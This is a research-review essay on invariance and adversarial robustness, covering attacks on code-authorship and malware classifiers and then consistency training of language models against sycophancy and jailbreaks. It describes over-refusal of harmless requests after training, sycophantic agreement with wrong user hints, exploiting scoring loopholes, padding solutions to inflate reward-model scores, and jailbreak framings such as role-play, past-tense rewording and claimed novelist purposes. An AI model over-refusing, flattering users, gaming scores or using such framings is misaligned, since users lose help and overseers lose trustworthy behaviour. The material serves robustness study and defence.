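Wang and colleagues tested invariance on classifiers that identify a program's author. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, had already shown that such classifiers are easy to fool. They collected 1,632 programs from a programming contest where 204 people had each solved the same eight problems. They trained a classifier on solutions to seven of the problems and tested how well it identified who wrote each solution to the eighth.

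They attacked two kinds of classifier. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it named the right author 90.4% of the time. The other was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step, and its accuracy was 88.4%. The attack needs only the scores that a classifier gives to each possible author:

1. Starting from the current version of the program, it tries many sequences of up to five edits and has the classifier score the results.
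2. It stores the scores in a tree of possible edits and spends more of its later tries on promising branches.
3. It applies the first edit with the best average score, then repeats the search from the new version.

The attack succeeded on 99% of the programs that the classifiers had originally attributed correctly, and reduced both classifiers' accuracy to about 1%. It usually added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in programs that averaged 74 lines.

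Quiring and colleagues also used the attack to imitate a chosen programmer. In tests with 20 programmers, it succeeded in 77% of attempts against the random forest and 81% against the LSTM when it had two sample programs by that programmer. Without samples, the rates were 71% and 69%.

All the edited programs gave the same output as the originals on the contest's test file, but Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that one of the edits does not strictly preserve behaviour. It replaces a text variable that can grow to any length with a fixed-length array, which holds 1,000 characters in the paper's example. A longer input could overrun the array, so the edit could change the program's correct security label without changing its correct author label.

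These edits don't change the correct author label, because changing a few lines automatically doesn't change who wrote the program. But they remove evidence of authorship, and a harmless rewrite can remove a lot of it. A classifier that used only layout identified 27.5% of the programmers before a formatting tool standardised indentation and bracket placement, and 4.5% afterwards. Random guessing would identify about 0.5%.

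### Rewriting programs into a standard form

Wang and colleagues defended these classifiers with a normalisation method they call "normalize-and-predict". An exact normaliser would find every variant of a program and always choose the same one, but there are usually far too many to find. If a program makes ten calls and each has three interchangeable versions, the calls alone give 3¹⁰ (59,049) variants.

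Their practical algorithm gives each program a score and makes only edits that lower it. The score is the sum of 16 counts, including the number of for loops, true-or-false values and unused variables. At each step, the algorithm looks for an edit that reduces one of the counts:

- It turns for loops into while loops.
- It replaces true and false with 1 and 0.
- It splits if statements so that each tests only one condition.
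- It deletes variables and functions that the program never uses.

A program with two for loops and one "false" gets three points from these features, and three edits bring that to zero. The score is a whole number that falls with every edit, so the process must end. But two variants of the same program can end in different forms, and the classifier may then still give them different answers.

The normaliser by Wang and colleagues covers 35 of the 42 possible edits in the attack by Quiring and colleagues. The edits it leaves out include function inlining, which can break larger projects, and the renaming of variables and functions. An attacker who imitates how someone chooses names may know that person's habits better than the classifier does, which could make the attack impossible to stop. Erasing all the names would defeat the imitation, but it would also "significantly obscure the ground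 truth".

In the group formula, renaming would put programs by many authors into one group. Wang and colleagues kept the evidence in the names and accepted that attackers could exploit it. That risk is considerable. Quiring and colleagues found that the family of edits that includes copying a person's names made up 38% of the edits in successful imitations against the random forest and 48% against the LSTM.

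### What normalisation cost and gained

The conference version reports these accuracies, averaged over the eight contest problems:

| Attack | Normalised forest | Normalised LSTM | Adversarially trained LSTM | Undefended forest | Undefended LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 78.7% | 76.7% | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| 35 edits, ignoring the normaliser | 72.3% | 73.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 21.1% |
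| 35 edits, planned around the normaliser | 70.5% | 71.2% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 21.1% |
| All 42 edits, planned around the normaliser | 37.3% | 49.9% | 25.2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

*Accuracy in naming the author, according to Wang and colleagues*

Without an attack, normalisation lowered the forest's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points and the LSTM's by 9.7. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the unavoidable loss from invariance. That is plausible, since a preference for one kind of loop helps to identify a programmer. But the experiment can't show how much of the drop was unavoidable and how much came from shortcomings of the trained classifiers. The formula requires the probability of each author given a program's exact form, which can't be estimated from one program per person and problem.

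The 35 edits the normaliser covers still lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 78.7% to 71.2%. They would have had no effect if the normaliser had been exact, so some variants of a program must have ended up in different forms.

The remaining seven edits reduced accuracy much more. With all 42 edits available, the attack lowered the normalised LSTM's accuracy to 49.9% and the forest's to 37.3%, and the forest's result varied widely between problems (±13.3 points). The earlier version of the paper reports the same two figures but says the attack used only the seven uncovered edits. The difference may matter little, because the attack mostly used those seven even when it had all 42.

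Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how many programs come from attackers. If a share a of them do, the normalised LSTM is more accurate than the undefended one once

49.0a > 9.7(1 − a),

where 49.0 is its advantage under the strongest attack and 9.7 is its disadvantage otherwise. This holds when a is above about 17%. For the random forest, the same calculation gives about 28%. A university checking coursework might see far fewer disguised programs than that, while an investigator of malware might see more.

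For reversible edits, Wang and colleagues prove that the best classifier that treats all variants alike has the same robust accuracy as the best one from adversarial training. The two approaches differ mainly in how much computation they need. Adversarial training requires a search for damaging variants, which is PSPACE-hard in general, and the attack by Quiring and colleagues takes minutes per program.

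Wang and colleagues wanted adversarial training to finish within a month, so they started from a trained LSTM, searched for new variants only once per pass through the data, and made each search much shallower. The resulting classifier reached about 60% accuracy against this weakened attack but only 30.8% against the full one. Training still took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. A faster search might close much of the gap. Adversarial training also lowered the LSTM's accuracy on unedited programs by 11.7 points, slightly more than normalisation did.

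### A case where the price was small

The conference version adds an experiment on malware, in which invariance reduced accuracy much less. The detector's only input is which of 22,761 library functions a program calls. An attacker can add calls, which is a one-way edit, or swap a call for an equivalent one, which is reversible. Wang and colleagues normalised the swaps by merging each set of equivalent functions into a single feature, and used adversarial training for the additions.

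| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | Malware missed under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training on added calls | 6.4% | 89.9% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training on added and swapped calls | 5.8% | 27.9% | 12.1% |
| Swaps normalised, adversarial training on added calls | 5.0% | 5.5% | 11.9% |

The combined defence raised false alarms by 1.9 points but missed slightly less malware than the undefended detector, even without an attack. A likely reason for the difference from the authorship experiment is that the choice between two equivalent functions is weak evidence of whether a program is malicious, whereas small stylistic choices are strong evidence of who wrote it.

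Normalisation can even help a classifier that is limited in what it can learn. Suppose a detector adds up points for each function a program calls. If two functions are interchangeable, a program that calls both gets points for both, although the second call may be no further evidence that the program is malicious. Wang and colleagues construct a case with five yes-or-no features in which no such points system classifies every variant correctly. After the two interchangeable features are merged, a system with weights of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and a threshold of 1 is always right. The group formula applies only to the best possible classifier, so a real classifier may become more accurate when it has fewer irrelevant details to learn.

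Wang and colleagues identified equivalent functions mostly by their names. They merged functions with the same name in different libraries, and ordinary functions with the "secure" versions whose names end in "_s". This may be harmless for a malware detector, but it could erase the difference that determines the label for a classifier that looks for vulnerabilities.

### When a budget limits the edits

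The group formula is of little use for pixel budgets. Repeated small changes can turn any image into any other, so if an attacker could make them without limit, all images would form a single group. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the best fully invariant classifier would then be right 10% of the time. Image defences only require the answer to stay correct within a fixed distance of each original. The lowest possible error then depends on where the regions around images of different classes overlap.

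Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack when two classes are equally common. If an attacker can turn an example of each class into the same input, no classifier can be right about both, because it must give that input one answer. They therefore find the minimum error by pairing off as many such conflicting examples as possible, using each only once.

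Suppose there are ten examples of each class, and at most six conflicting pairs. Any classifier must get at least one example in each pair wrong, so its error under attack is at least 6 out of 20, or 30%. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this minimum. They express the result through optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two distributions at the lowest cost. A pair costs 0 if its examples conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest possible average cost, the lowest possible error is

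(1 − C) / 2.

Here four of the ten pairs have to cost 1, so C is 0.4 and the formula again gives 30%.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculate exactly how much accuracy a classifier must give up when the classes have bell-shaped distributions. For example, suppose two classes have values centred on −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier separates them at zero and has an error rate of 2.3%. An attacker who can shift any value by 1 effectively moves the centres to −1 and +1, which raises the minimum error rate to 15.9%. If the attacker can shift values by 2, the centres meet and no classifier can do better than guessing.

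With more than two classes, counting pairs is not enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, consider every set of examples from different classes that an attacker could turn into one shared input. Let p(v) be the probability of example v, and q(v) the chance that the classifier gets v right under attack. The best robust accuracy is the largest value of

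Σ p(v) · q(v),

provided that the values of q in each conflicting set add up to no more than 1. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve if it isn't too large. It also reproduces both of the earlier examples, giving 0.056 for the ransomware pair and 0.98 for the one-way edits.

Suppose there are three equally likely examples, each from a different class. If the attacker can turn all three into the same input, the best robust accuracy is one third. If the attacker can turn any two into the same input, but not all three, the best robust accuracy is one half. The classifier achieves this by choosing at random between the two classes whenever it receives a shared input. A classifier that always gave the same answer to the same input could classify only one of the three examples correctly under attack, so its robust accuracy would still be one third at best.

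The number of sets to check grows very quickly, reaching about 10³⁷ for the CIFAR-10 training images (5,000 in each of ten classes). Dai and colleagues therefore also solve a version that ignores the larger sets. Leaving out those conflicts makes the task look easier, so the result may understate the lowest possible error but never overstates it.

The limits rest on different assumptions:

| Result | What the classifier must do | Assumptions |
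|---|---|---|
| Group formula, Wang and colleagues | Give one answer throughout each connected group | A known list of edits, which the attacker may repeat without limit, and known label probabilities |
| Transport bound, Bhagoji and colleagues | Be right about every input the attacker can reach from the original | Two equally common classes, a known set of reachable inputs for each example, and some technical conditions on those sets |
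| Linear program, Dai and colleagues | The same, but it may answer at random | A finite set of examples and known overlaps between their reachable inputs |

The last two results give the lowest possible error on the particular dataset they are applied to. A larger sample may contain closer pairs from different classes, and so more conflicts.

These limits only partly explain why existing defences perform poorly. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the lowest possible error with the errors of robustly trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images. The gap between them widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues found a much larger gap with several classes than earlier work had found with two. So most of the accuracy these networks lose at large budgets may be avoidable in principle, although the calculations don't show how to avoid the loss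 in practice.

A small minimum error also doesn't show that a budget is safe, because all three calculations treat the original label as correct for every edited input. If MNIST contains no 3 close enough to a particular 8, no conflict is counted for that 8, even if an attacker could redraw it as a 3 within the budget.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to derive limits on robustness. It recommends ordinary training on data that already includes attacked examples, instead of adversarial training on normal data. If those examples keep the labels of the originals, this approach also trains the classifier on wrong labels whenever an attack changes the correct one.

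### Why a better distance can't fully solve the problem

A distance that matches human judgement could avoid these losses, because a budget would never include an image from another class, but it would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. In their proof of this, Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image x, all images with the same label as x are closer to it than any image with a different label.

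With an aligned distance for digits, someone could build a perfect classifier from ten labelled images, one of each digit. The classifier would give every new image the label of the closest example. A new 3, for instance, would always be closer to the example 3 than to any of the other nine.

Conversely, anyone who can build a perfect classifier can also build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't.

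The proof assumes that each image has one true label, fixed by its content. It doesn't apply to the zip tools and ransomware that share a recorded form, because a distance between records can't separate programs whose records are identical. It also concerns only perfect alignment, so a distance that ranks most images correctly could still be useful.

The same reasoning applies to lists of edits. If a list connected all the 3s to one another but never to another digit, and did the same for every other class, its groups would be the classes, and finding an image's group would amount to classifying it. A defender can settle for a list that never connects two classes but leaves each class split into many groups. A list that only allows renaming local variables does this for most security labels. The classifier still has to learn the correct label for each group.

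## Should a language model answer every rewording of a request in the same way?

One user asks a language model for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, the largest whole number that divides both. Another asks the same question but suggests 14, because dividing 56 by 21 leaves a remainder of 14. The answer is 7 in both cases, but the best reply to the second user also explains that the method needs another step. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a similar pair of prompts as an example of its training data.

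The "label" of a request is the best response to it, which can have several parts. Here the user's suggestion leaves the number unchanged but changes the explanation that should come with it. A developer who wants a model to ignore added words therefore has to decide which parts of the response should stay the same.

### Training a model to ignore added words

Developers mostly want this invariance to prevent sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy means adopting a user's stated view even when it is wrong. A jailbreak is a rewording, such as a role-playing story, that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. In both cases the model responds well to the plain request, so developers can train it to give the same response to the altered request, a method called consistency training.

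Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced, works on the model's output:

1. Pair each plain prompt with a version that adds a misleading hint or a jailbreak.
2. Record the model's response to the plain prompt.
3. Train the model to give that same response, word for word, to the altered prompt.

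The target is therefore an inherited label.

Activation consistency training (ACT), their own method, works on the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. It minimises the average of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h stands for these numbers in the model during training and h₀ for the same numbers in the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the words at the end that both prompts share.

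To test whether this could work, the researchers first took the internal activations that a small model, Gemma 2 2B, produced on the plain prompt and copied them into the model while it read the altered one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Training achieved only part of that gain.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
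| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

*How often models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, according to Irpan and colleagues*

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had the least room to improve. Its improvement with ACT is within the margin of error, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8%.

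### Refusing harmless requests

BCT was far more effective than ACT against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues measured these refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, and with harmless requests from WildJailbreak that imitate the style of a jailbreak. A typical harmless request that looks dangerous is a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

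| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before training | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that worked, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had virtually no effect on harmless requests. The results for the four Gemma models fit that conclusion, but Gemini answered about seven fewer of the 86 XSTest requests after ACT. With so few requests, that drop could be due to chance. The drop on WildJailbreak after BCT, from 98.1% to 73.1%, is too large to be due to chance.

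The two tests catch different mistakes. XSTest requests resemble harmful ones but mean something else, so a model that treats the two alike is ignoring a difference in meaning that should change its answer. The WildJailbreak requests are harmless beneath their wrapping, so if the model had learned to ignore the wrapping, it would have answered them as it answers plain harmless requests. Its refusals suggest that it had learned to associate the wrapping with refusal.

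The training data could easily have taught it that. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the jailbreak, so every target was a refusal. They deliberately left out harmless requests to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce the problem. They also chose the training settings by balancing safety against results on OR-Bench, another over-refusal test. Some other settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less.

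In BCT, the model learns to copy responses recorded before training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead had the model write its own response to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, given the plain prompt instead, then computes how likely it would have been to write each word of that response. Training moves the model's probabilities closer to the frozen copy's.

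On average, the three models chose the wrong answer the user suggested 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method. They would have chosen some of those answers without the suggestion, so the suggestion itself raised the rate by 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after BCT and 2.4 after the new method.

The side effects varied a lot. Jailbreak training with BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 6.8%, while the new method lowered it only to 88.4%. However, BCT training here made nine passes through the data, whereas Irpan and colleagues made one, so the collapse may be due more to the settings than to BCT itself. But with Qwen3-8B, the new method lowered the score on the same test from 80.8% to 59.2%, about as much as BCT did.

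An example from Han and colleagues also shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a failure. A user asks for a film scene in which a swindler tricks someone into revealing bank details. The model trained with BCT wrote a scene, which Han and colleagues present as a successful jailbreak. The model trained with their method refused, as the original model does when asked plainly for a fraud script. But a screenwriter could have good reason to want such a scene. Whether refusal is the best response depends on whether the scene would be of real use to a swindler, and the refusal of the plain request doesn't settle that.

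### What is a user's opinion worth?

A user's opinion doesn't change the true answer to a factual question, so adding one to a prompt is one of the clearest cases where a model's answer should stay the same. In one question that Han and colleagues used, the user adds that a leading expert favours saturated fat as the factor that raises the risk of lung cancer. The correct option is still high-dose beta-carotene supplements.

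But an opinion can still be evidence about the answer, as the zip makers' marker was. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and the user suggests B. If users are right 80% of the time, the probability of B rises to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73,

and the model should switch. If users guess at random, B stays at 40%. If a tester always suggests a wrong option, B must be wrong.

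In the sycophancy experiments by Irpan and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, every suggestion from the user was wrong, so the tests could not detect any harm from ignoring the user.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked for that drawback in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models with BCT, ACT and two other methods. One, from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), matches how the model distributes its attention over the prompt. The other rewards a model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the hint as without it.

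They then took questions that a model got wrong without a hint and added a hint suggesting either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of the questions. After training, the models followed both kinds far less often, and the drop was about as large for correct hints as for wrong ones.

This is probably because a model can satisfy all four training objectives by ignoring the hint. Only 239 of the 1,213 training hints (20%) named the correct option. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so on four-option questions such hints would be slight evidence against the option they name. Training on this data is therefore unlikely to teach a model when to trust a user.

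Gupta and colleagues also tried a version of BCT whose targets depended on whether the hint was correct. Correct hints kept more of their influence, but so did wrong ones, so the models still didn't distinguish between them.

The effect of the training also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training hint came before the question, and when the hint came at the very end of the prompt instead, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the influence of wrong hints. Like the vulnerability detectors trained on rewritten code, the models had learned to handle the particular edits they were shown. Both models were small and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering might behave differently.

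Africa and Mani studied models with the opposite history. They first trained models on divisor problems in which the user's suggestion was always correct and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong suggestions too. Consistency training with ACT raised the rate of wrongful agreement by a further 18.8 percentage points on average. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but this result varied so much between runs that it could be chance.

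The earlier studies, which this result seems to contradict, used models that usually responded well to plain prompts. Africa and Mani explain that their own models' responses to plain prompts often already contained the fault, so the training spread it. An inherited label can be wrong even if the edit is harmless, because nobody checked the original. The same two methods also made models less likely to exploit loopholes in how their work is scored. ACT lowered the rate of this fault by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

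### Details that change the best response

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, defines an invariance as a change to the input that should leave the output unchanged. It suggests similar objectives for reducing sycophancy, social bias and sensitivity to paraphrase. The difficulty in applying this definition is deciding which changes should leave the output unchanged.

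A patient's sex doesn't affect how to clean a small cut, but it matters when the patient has sudden pain in the lower abdomen, because only someone who can become pregnant can have an ectopic pregnancy. Training a medical assistant to give the same advice after every swap of "he" and "she" might remove a bias from its advice about cuts but introduce a dangerous error into its advice about abdominal pain. Swapping identity terms in comments caused the same problem for toxicity classifiers.

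Age can also change which response is best. Han and colleagues include a request for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. A safety guideline warns against giving uncut cherry tomatoes to children under 24 months, so the best response differs from the one for an adult and might offer a recipe with the tomatoes cut up. The model trained with their method refused to give any recipe with whole tomatoes, although its frozen copy had instructions to answer helpfully and not to refuse.

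Tense can change a question too. "How do doctors treat a fever?" calls for current medical advice, while "How did doctors treat a fever?" may call for an account of bloodletting. Attackers also change the tense to disguise a request for instructions as a request for history. A model that gives both versions the same response blocks the disguise but doesn't properly answer real historical questions, while a model that always accepts the historical framing answers those questions but also lets attackers obtain instructions.

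A stated purpose is harder to handle, because anyone can claim one. If attackers learn that a model helps novelists, they will say they are writing novels, and the claim will stop being evidence about who is asking, just as the marker stopped being evidence once ransomware authors copied it. The stated purpose may still change what the user is asking for. A novelist usually needs a convincing scene rather than working instructions, so a model can respond to the stated purpose whether or not it is true.

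Africa and Mani's training data includes a borderline case. In one prompt, a user asks whether to leave a small emergency fund in a savings account. In the altered prompt, the user adds that they will accept significant risks for higher returns. The training target for both is the model's response to the first prompt. The main advice may well be the same, since the money has to be available in an emergency. But a good adviser would explain why the user's appetite for risk matters less for this money than for other savings, and a response written for the first prompt can't address a preference the user hadn't mentioned.

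These cases suggest that a model's responses to reworded requests need not match word for word. For the divisor problem, a developer could require only that the number stay the same. Of the four methods Gupta and colleagues compared, the one based on how often the model picks the suggested option comes closest to this, because it doesn't constrain the rest of the response. For open-ended advice, someone still has to decide which part of the response should stay the same.

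### Tools that reword prompts

Researchers who test models for consistency often generate the altered prompts automatically. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a tool with 68 kinds of edit, including typing errors, extra spaces, changed date formats, paraphrases and added emotional appeals. Some of these should clearly make no difference, but in a preview of a larger study, a doubled space changed a model's answer to a science question from right to wrong.

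Average accuracy can hide such instability. When the tool replaced words with others that people easily confuse with them, about fifty of each model's answers changed, but its accuracy barely changed because the edit corrected nearly as many answers as it made wrong.

Tran also had another language model judge whether the edits in 313 pairs preserved meaning. The average rate of "same meaning" verdicts was only 0.67 for edits meant to preserve meaning, compared with 0.15 for edits meant to change the content. Formatting changes scored 1.00, while edits that added a persona or an emotional appeal scored low.

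A low score here doesn't mean that the best answer changed. Adding how eager you are to know the capital of France changes the message, but the answer is still Paris. The judge could also be too lenient. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question. A tester therefore has to check directly whether the best answer changed, as the relabelling studies of text classifiers did for labels.

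### An extra number in a mathematics problem

Anyone can check the answer to a school mathematics problem by working through it. Mirzadeh and colleagues relied on this for GSM-NoOp, a test introduced in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They gave each problem an extra clause that seems relevant but, in their view, requires no operation. Language models' accuracy fell by up to 65%.

Futurism's *Fake It Till You Make It* reprints the best-known example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but many models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

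The subtraction is wrong but understandable. School problems rarely include a number that the pupil doesn't need, so mentioning one hints that it matters, much as a speaker's choice of "half empty" can be informative. Small changes to the problem would also make the clause relevant. If five of the kiwis were rotten and the question asked how many Oliver could sell, 185 would be correct.

A test that treats every added clause as irrelevant may therefore have some wrong answers in its key. The test's original data were never released, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about the leading models of 2026, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 1,000 problems, of which 945 were usable. Two models then classified the clauses as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and the researchers filtered the problems using the labels from GPT-5.5, which had not written the clauses.

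As with attacks on text classifiers, checking the labels matters more as models improve. If 3% of the added clauses change the correct answer, a perfect model scores 97% against the original answer key. Outdated answers at that rate can't explain a drop of 65%, but they could account for every apparent error of a model that scores 97%.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of the clause's meaning from that of the extra number. A neutral clause containing the same number lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points when models answered directly and by 5.2 when they wrote out their reasoning. The misleading clause lowered it by roughly 10 points in both cases. A neutral clause with no number had no detectable effect. So about half or more of the drop came from the presence of another number, and that part is hard to defend as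 the result of a sensible reading of the problem.

Small models can do much worse when a problem includes distracting facts. *DAGGER* (2026) added such facts to mathematics problems in Bangla, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models designed to reason at length lost 14 to 20 points. These results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

### Rewriting a correct solution

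The final answer is easy to check, but each step of a solution can also have a correct label. Process reward models score these steps, and developers use the scores to train other models. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models with edits meant to preserve a solution's quality. The edits added redundant steps, reordered independent steps, or inserted phrases such as "clearly".

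Redundant steps can raise a score by simple arithmetic. If a solution's score is the average over its steps, adding m steps to the original k changes it by

m/(k + m) × (average score of the new steps − average score of the old ones).

If a solution's four steps average 0.6, adding two restatements that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.7. For one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, added steps raised the score by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions.

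Shihab and colleagues had three experts check 500 altered solutions to see whether the edits were harmless. The experts didn't know the scores or which kind of edit they were seeing.

| Edit | Final answer unchanged | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% |

At least 5.4% of the reordered solutions kept the right answer but no longer had valid reasoning. Comparing final answers would have missed these cases, which matter because a process reward model is supposed to score the reasoning.

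The researchers removed invalid edits and unreadable outputs, which left 4,687 of the original 5,000 solutions. Some invalid edits probably remained. If 11.3% of all reorderings were invalid, as in the sample, about 565 of the 5,000 solutions would have been invalid, but the researchers removed only 313 in total.

Reordering the steps raised the score from one model, Math-Shepherd, by more than a tenth in 32.8% of solutions. But bad edits can't explain this increase, because a reordering that breaks the reasoning would justify a lower score.

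## Can a defender choose better which changes to ignore?

Ideally, a classifier would ignore every edit that keeps the correct label and respond to every edit that changes it. The most direct way to get closer is to have people look at the edited inputs. Researchers have also tried adjusting the labels automatically, changing the goal of training, and using features that attackers can't freely alter.

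### Checking the edits

Rauter and colleagues had ten people each label the same 500 edited digits, for a total of 5,000 judgements. The new labels did much less damage in training than the inherited ones. Adversarial training would need far more judgements, since 110 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 produce 5.5 million edited images. Nobody can label these images in advance, because each edit depends on the state of the network at that point in training.

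A developer can check a random sample of edits instead. If reviewers find no changed label among 300 edits, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no changed labels only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A rate that low may be good enough for random augmentation, but an attack selects the edits that change the classifier's answer, so changed labels can be far more common among its apparent successes.

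Reviewers can tell when an 8 has become a 3, but they can't tell who wrote a paraphrased essay or whether a marker in a program's code is evidence that the program is harmless.

Another check is to add edits that are meant to destroy the label and see whether the answers change. Zheng and Kurban (2026), in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They were auditing a method for choosing among a model's answers:

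1. The model answers a question eight times, writing out its reasoning.
2. It also sees six altered versions of the image, for instance with a crop, a masked background or a small rotation, and gives four short answers to each.
3. Each candidate answer scores one point per reasoned answer, plus λ times the share of matching short answers, added up over the six versions. The main experiments used λ = 2.

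In one example, the wording of the question suggested "seed" but the picture showed that the answer was "leaf". Five of the reasoned answers were "seed" and three were "leaf". If three of the four short answers to each altered image are "leaf" and the fourth is "seed", then with equal weights for the six versions, "leaf" wins with a score of 3 + 2 × 6 × 0.75 = 12, against 5 + 2 × 6 × 0.25 = 8 for "seed".

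The control edit crops out the part of the image that contains the evidence. If the model was using that evidence, its support for the answer should fall. To test whether the altered images were needed, the researchers also sampled the same number of short answers using only the original image.

| Test | Reasoned answers only | Plus altered images | Plus short answers on the original | Drop in support after the destructive crop |
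|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 0.478 |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 0.025 |
| MMMU (many academic subjects) | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 0.071 |
| ViLP (misleading wording) | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 0.445 |

*Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, according to Zheng and Kurban*

On TextVQA, short answers to the unaltered image did at least as well as the method, which had seemed to add 31.8 percentage points. A large drop in support on a particular question also didn't predict that the altered images would help on that question.

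The destructive crop is of limited use for checking edits. A large drop in accuracy shows that the answer depended on the removed part, but not that the milder edits kept the correct answer, which Zheng and Kurban take to be true by construction. A small drop is hard to interpret because the crops may often have left the evidence in place. In an earlier run, replacing the altered MMMU images with blanks lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 23.3%, so the images clearly mattered.

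### Changing the label along with the edit

If a developer knows how an edit affects the label, they can update the label to match. Harel-Canada and colleagues call such edits "sibylvariant". Some turn one class into another, as when "I love pizza" becomes "I hate pizza". Others mix two texts and split the label according to each text's share of the words. Joining 30 words about surfing to 10 words about machine learning gives a text labelled 75% surfing and 25% machine learning. An adaptive version mixes the classes that the classifier currently confuses most often.

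They trained BERT classifiers on six text datasets, with 10, 200 or 2,500 examples per class. Label-changing edits gave the highest accuracy in 16 of the 18 cases. The gains were largest when data was scarce. With 10 IMDB film reviews per class, accuracy was 64.7% without edits, 76.2% with label-preserving edits and 79.7% with label-changing ones. With 2,500 per class, the three figures were 90.0%, 89.7% and 90.9%.

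The comparison somewhat favours the label-changing edits, because their score in each case is the best of seven training methods, while the score for label-preserving edits is the best of two. Some margins were tiny, such as 99.06% against 99.00%, so a few of the 16 wins could be due to having more methods to choose from. In a smaller test of single edits, the best label-changing edit raised accuracy by 4.26 points, and inserting random characters, which keeps the label, raised it by 3.55.

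The effect on robustness was mixed. Topic classifiers generally became harder to attack, but on Yelp reviews TextFooler's success rate rose from 48% to 61%, and DeepWordBug's from 20% to 39%. TextFooler's word substitutions often change a review's sentiment, so a classifier that has learned the difference between "love" and "hate" may be right to change its prediction. This explanation can't account for the DeepWordBug result, because DeepWordBug only misspells words.

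The method also needs a rule that predicts the new label correctly. Replacing "love" with "hate" reverses the sentiment of "I love pizza", but "People who love the book will find this film dull" stays negative after the same change. Word counts are also a rough guide, since a short verdict at the end of a review can outweigh a long plot summary. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that their mixed labels may not be ideal for this reason.

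### Less confident labels for harsher crops

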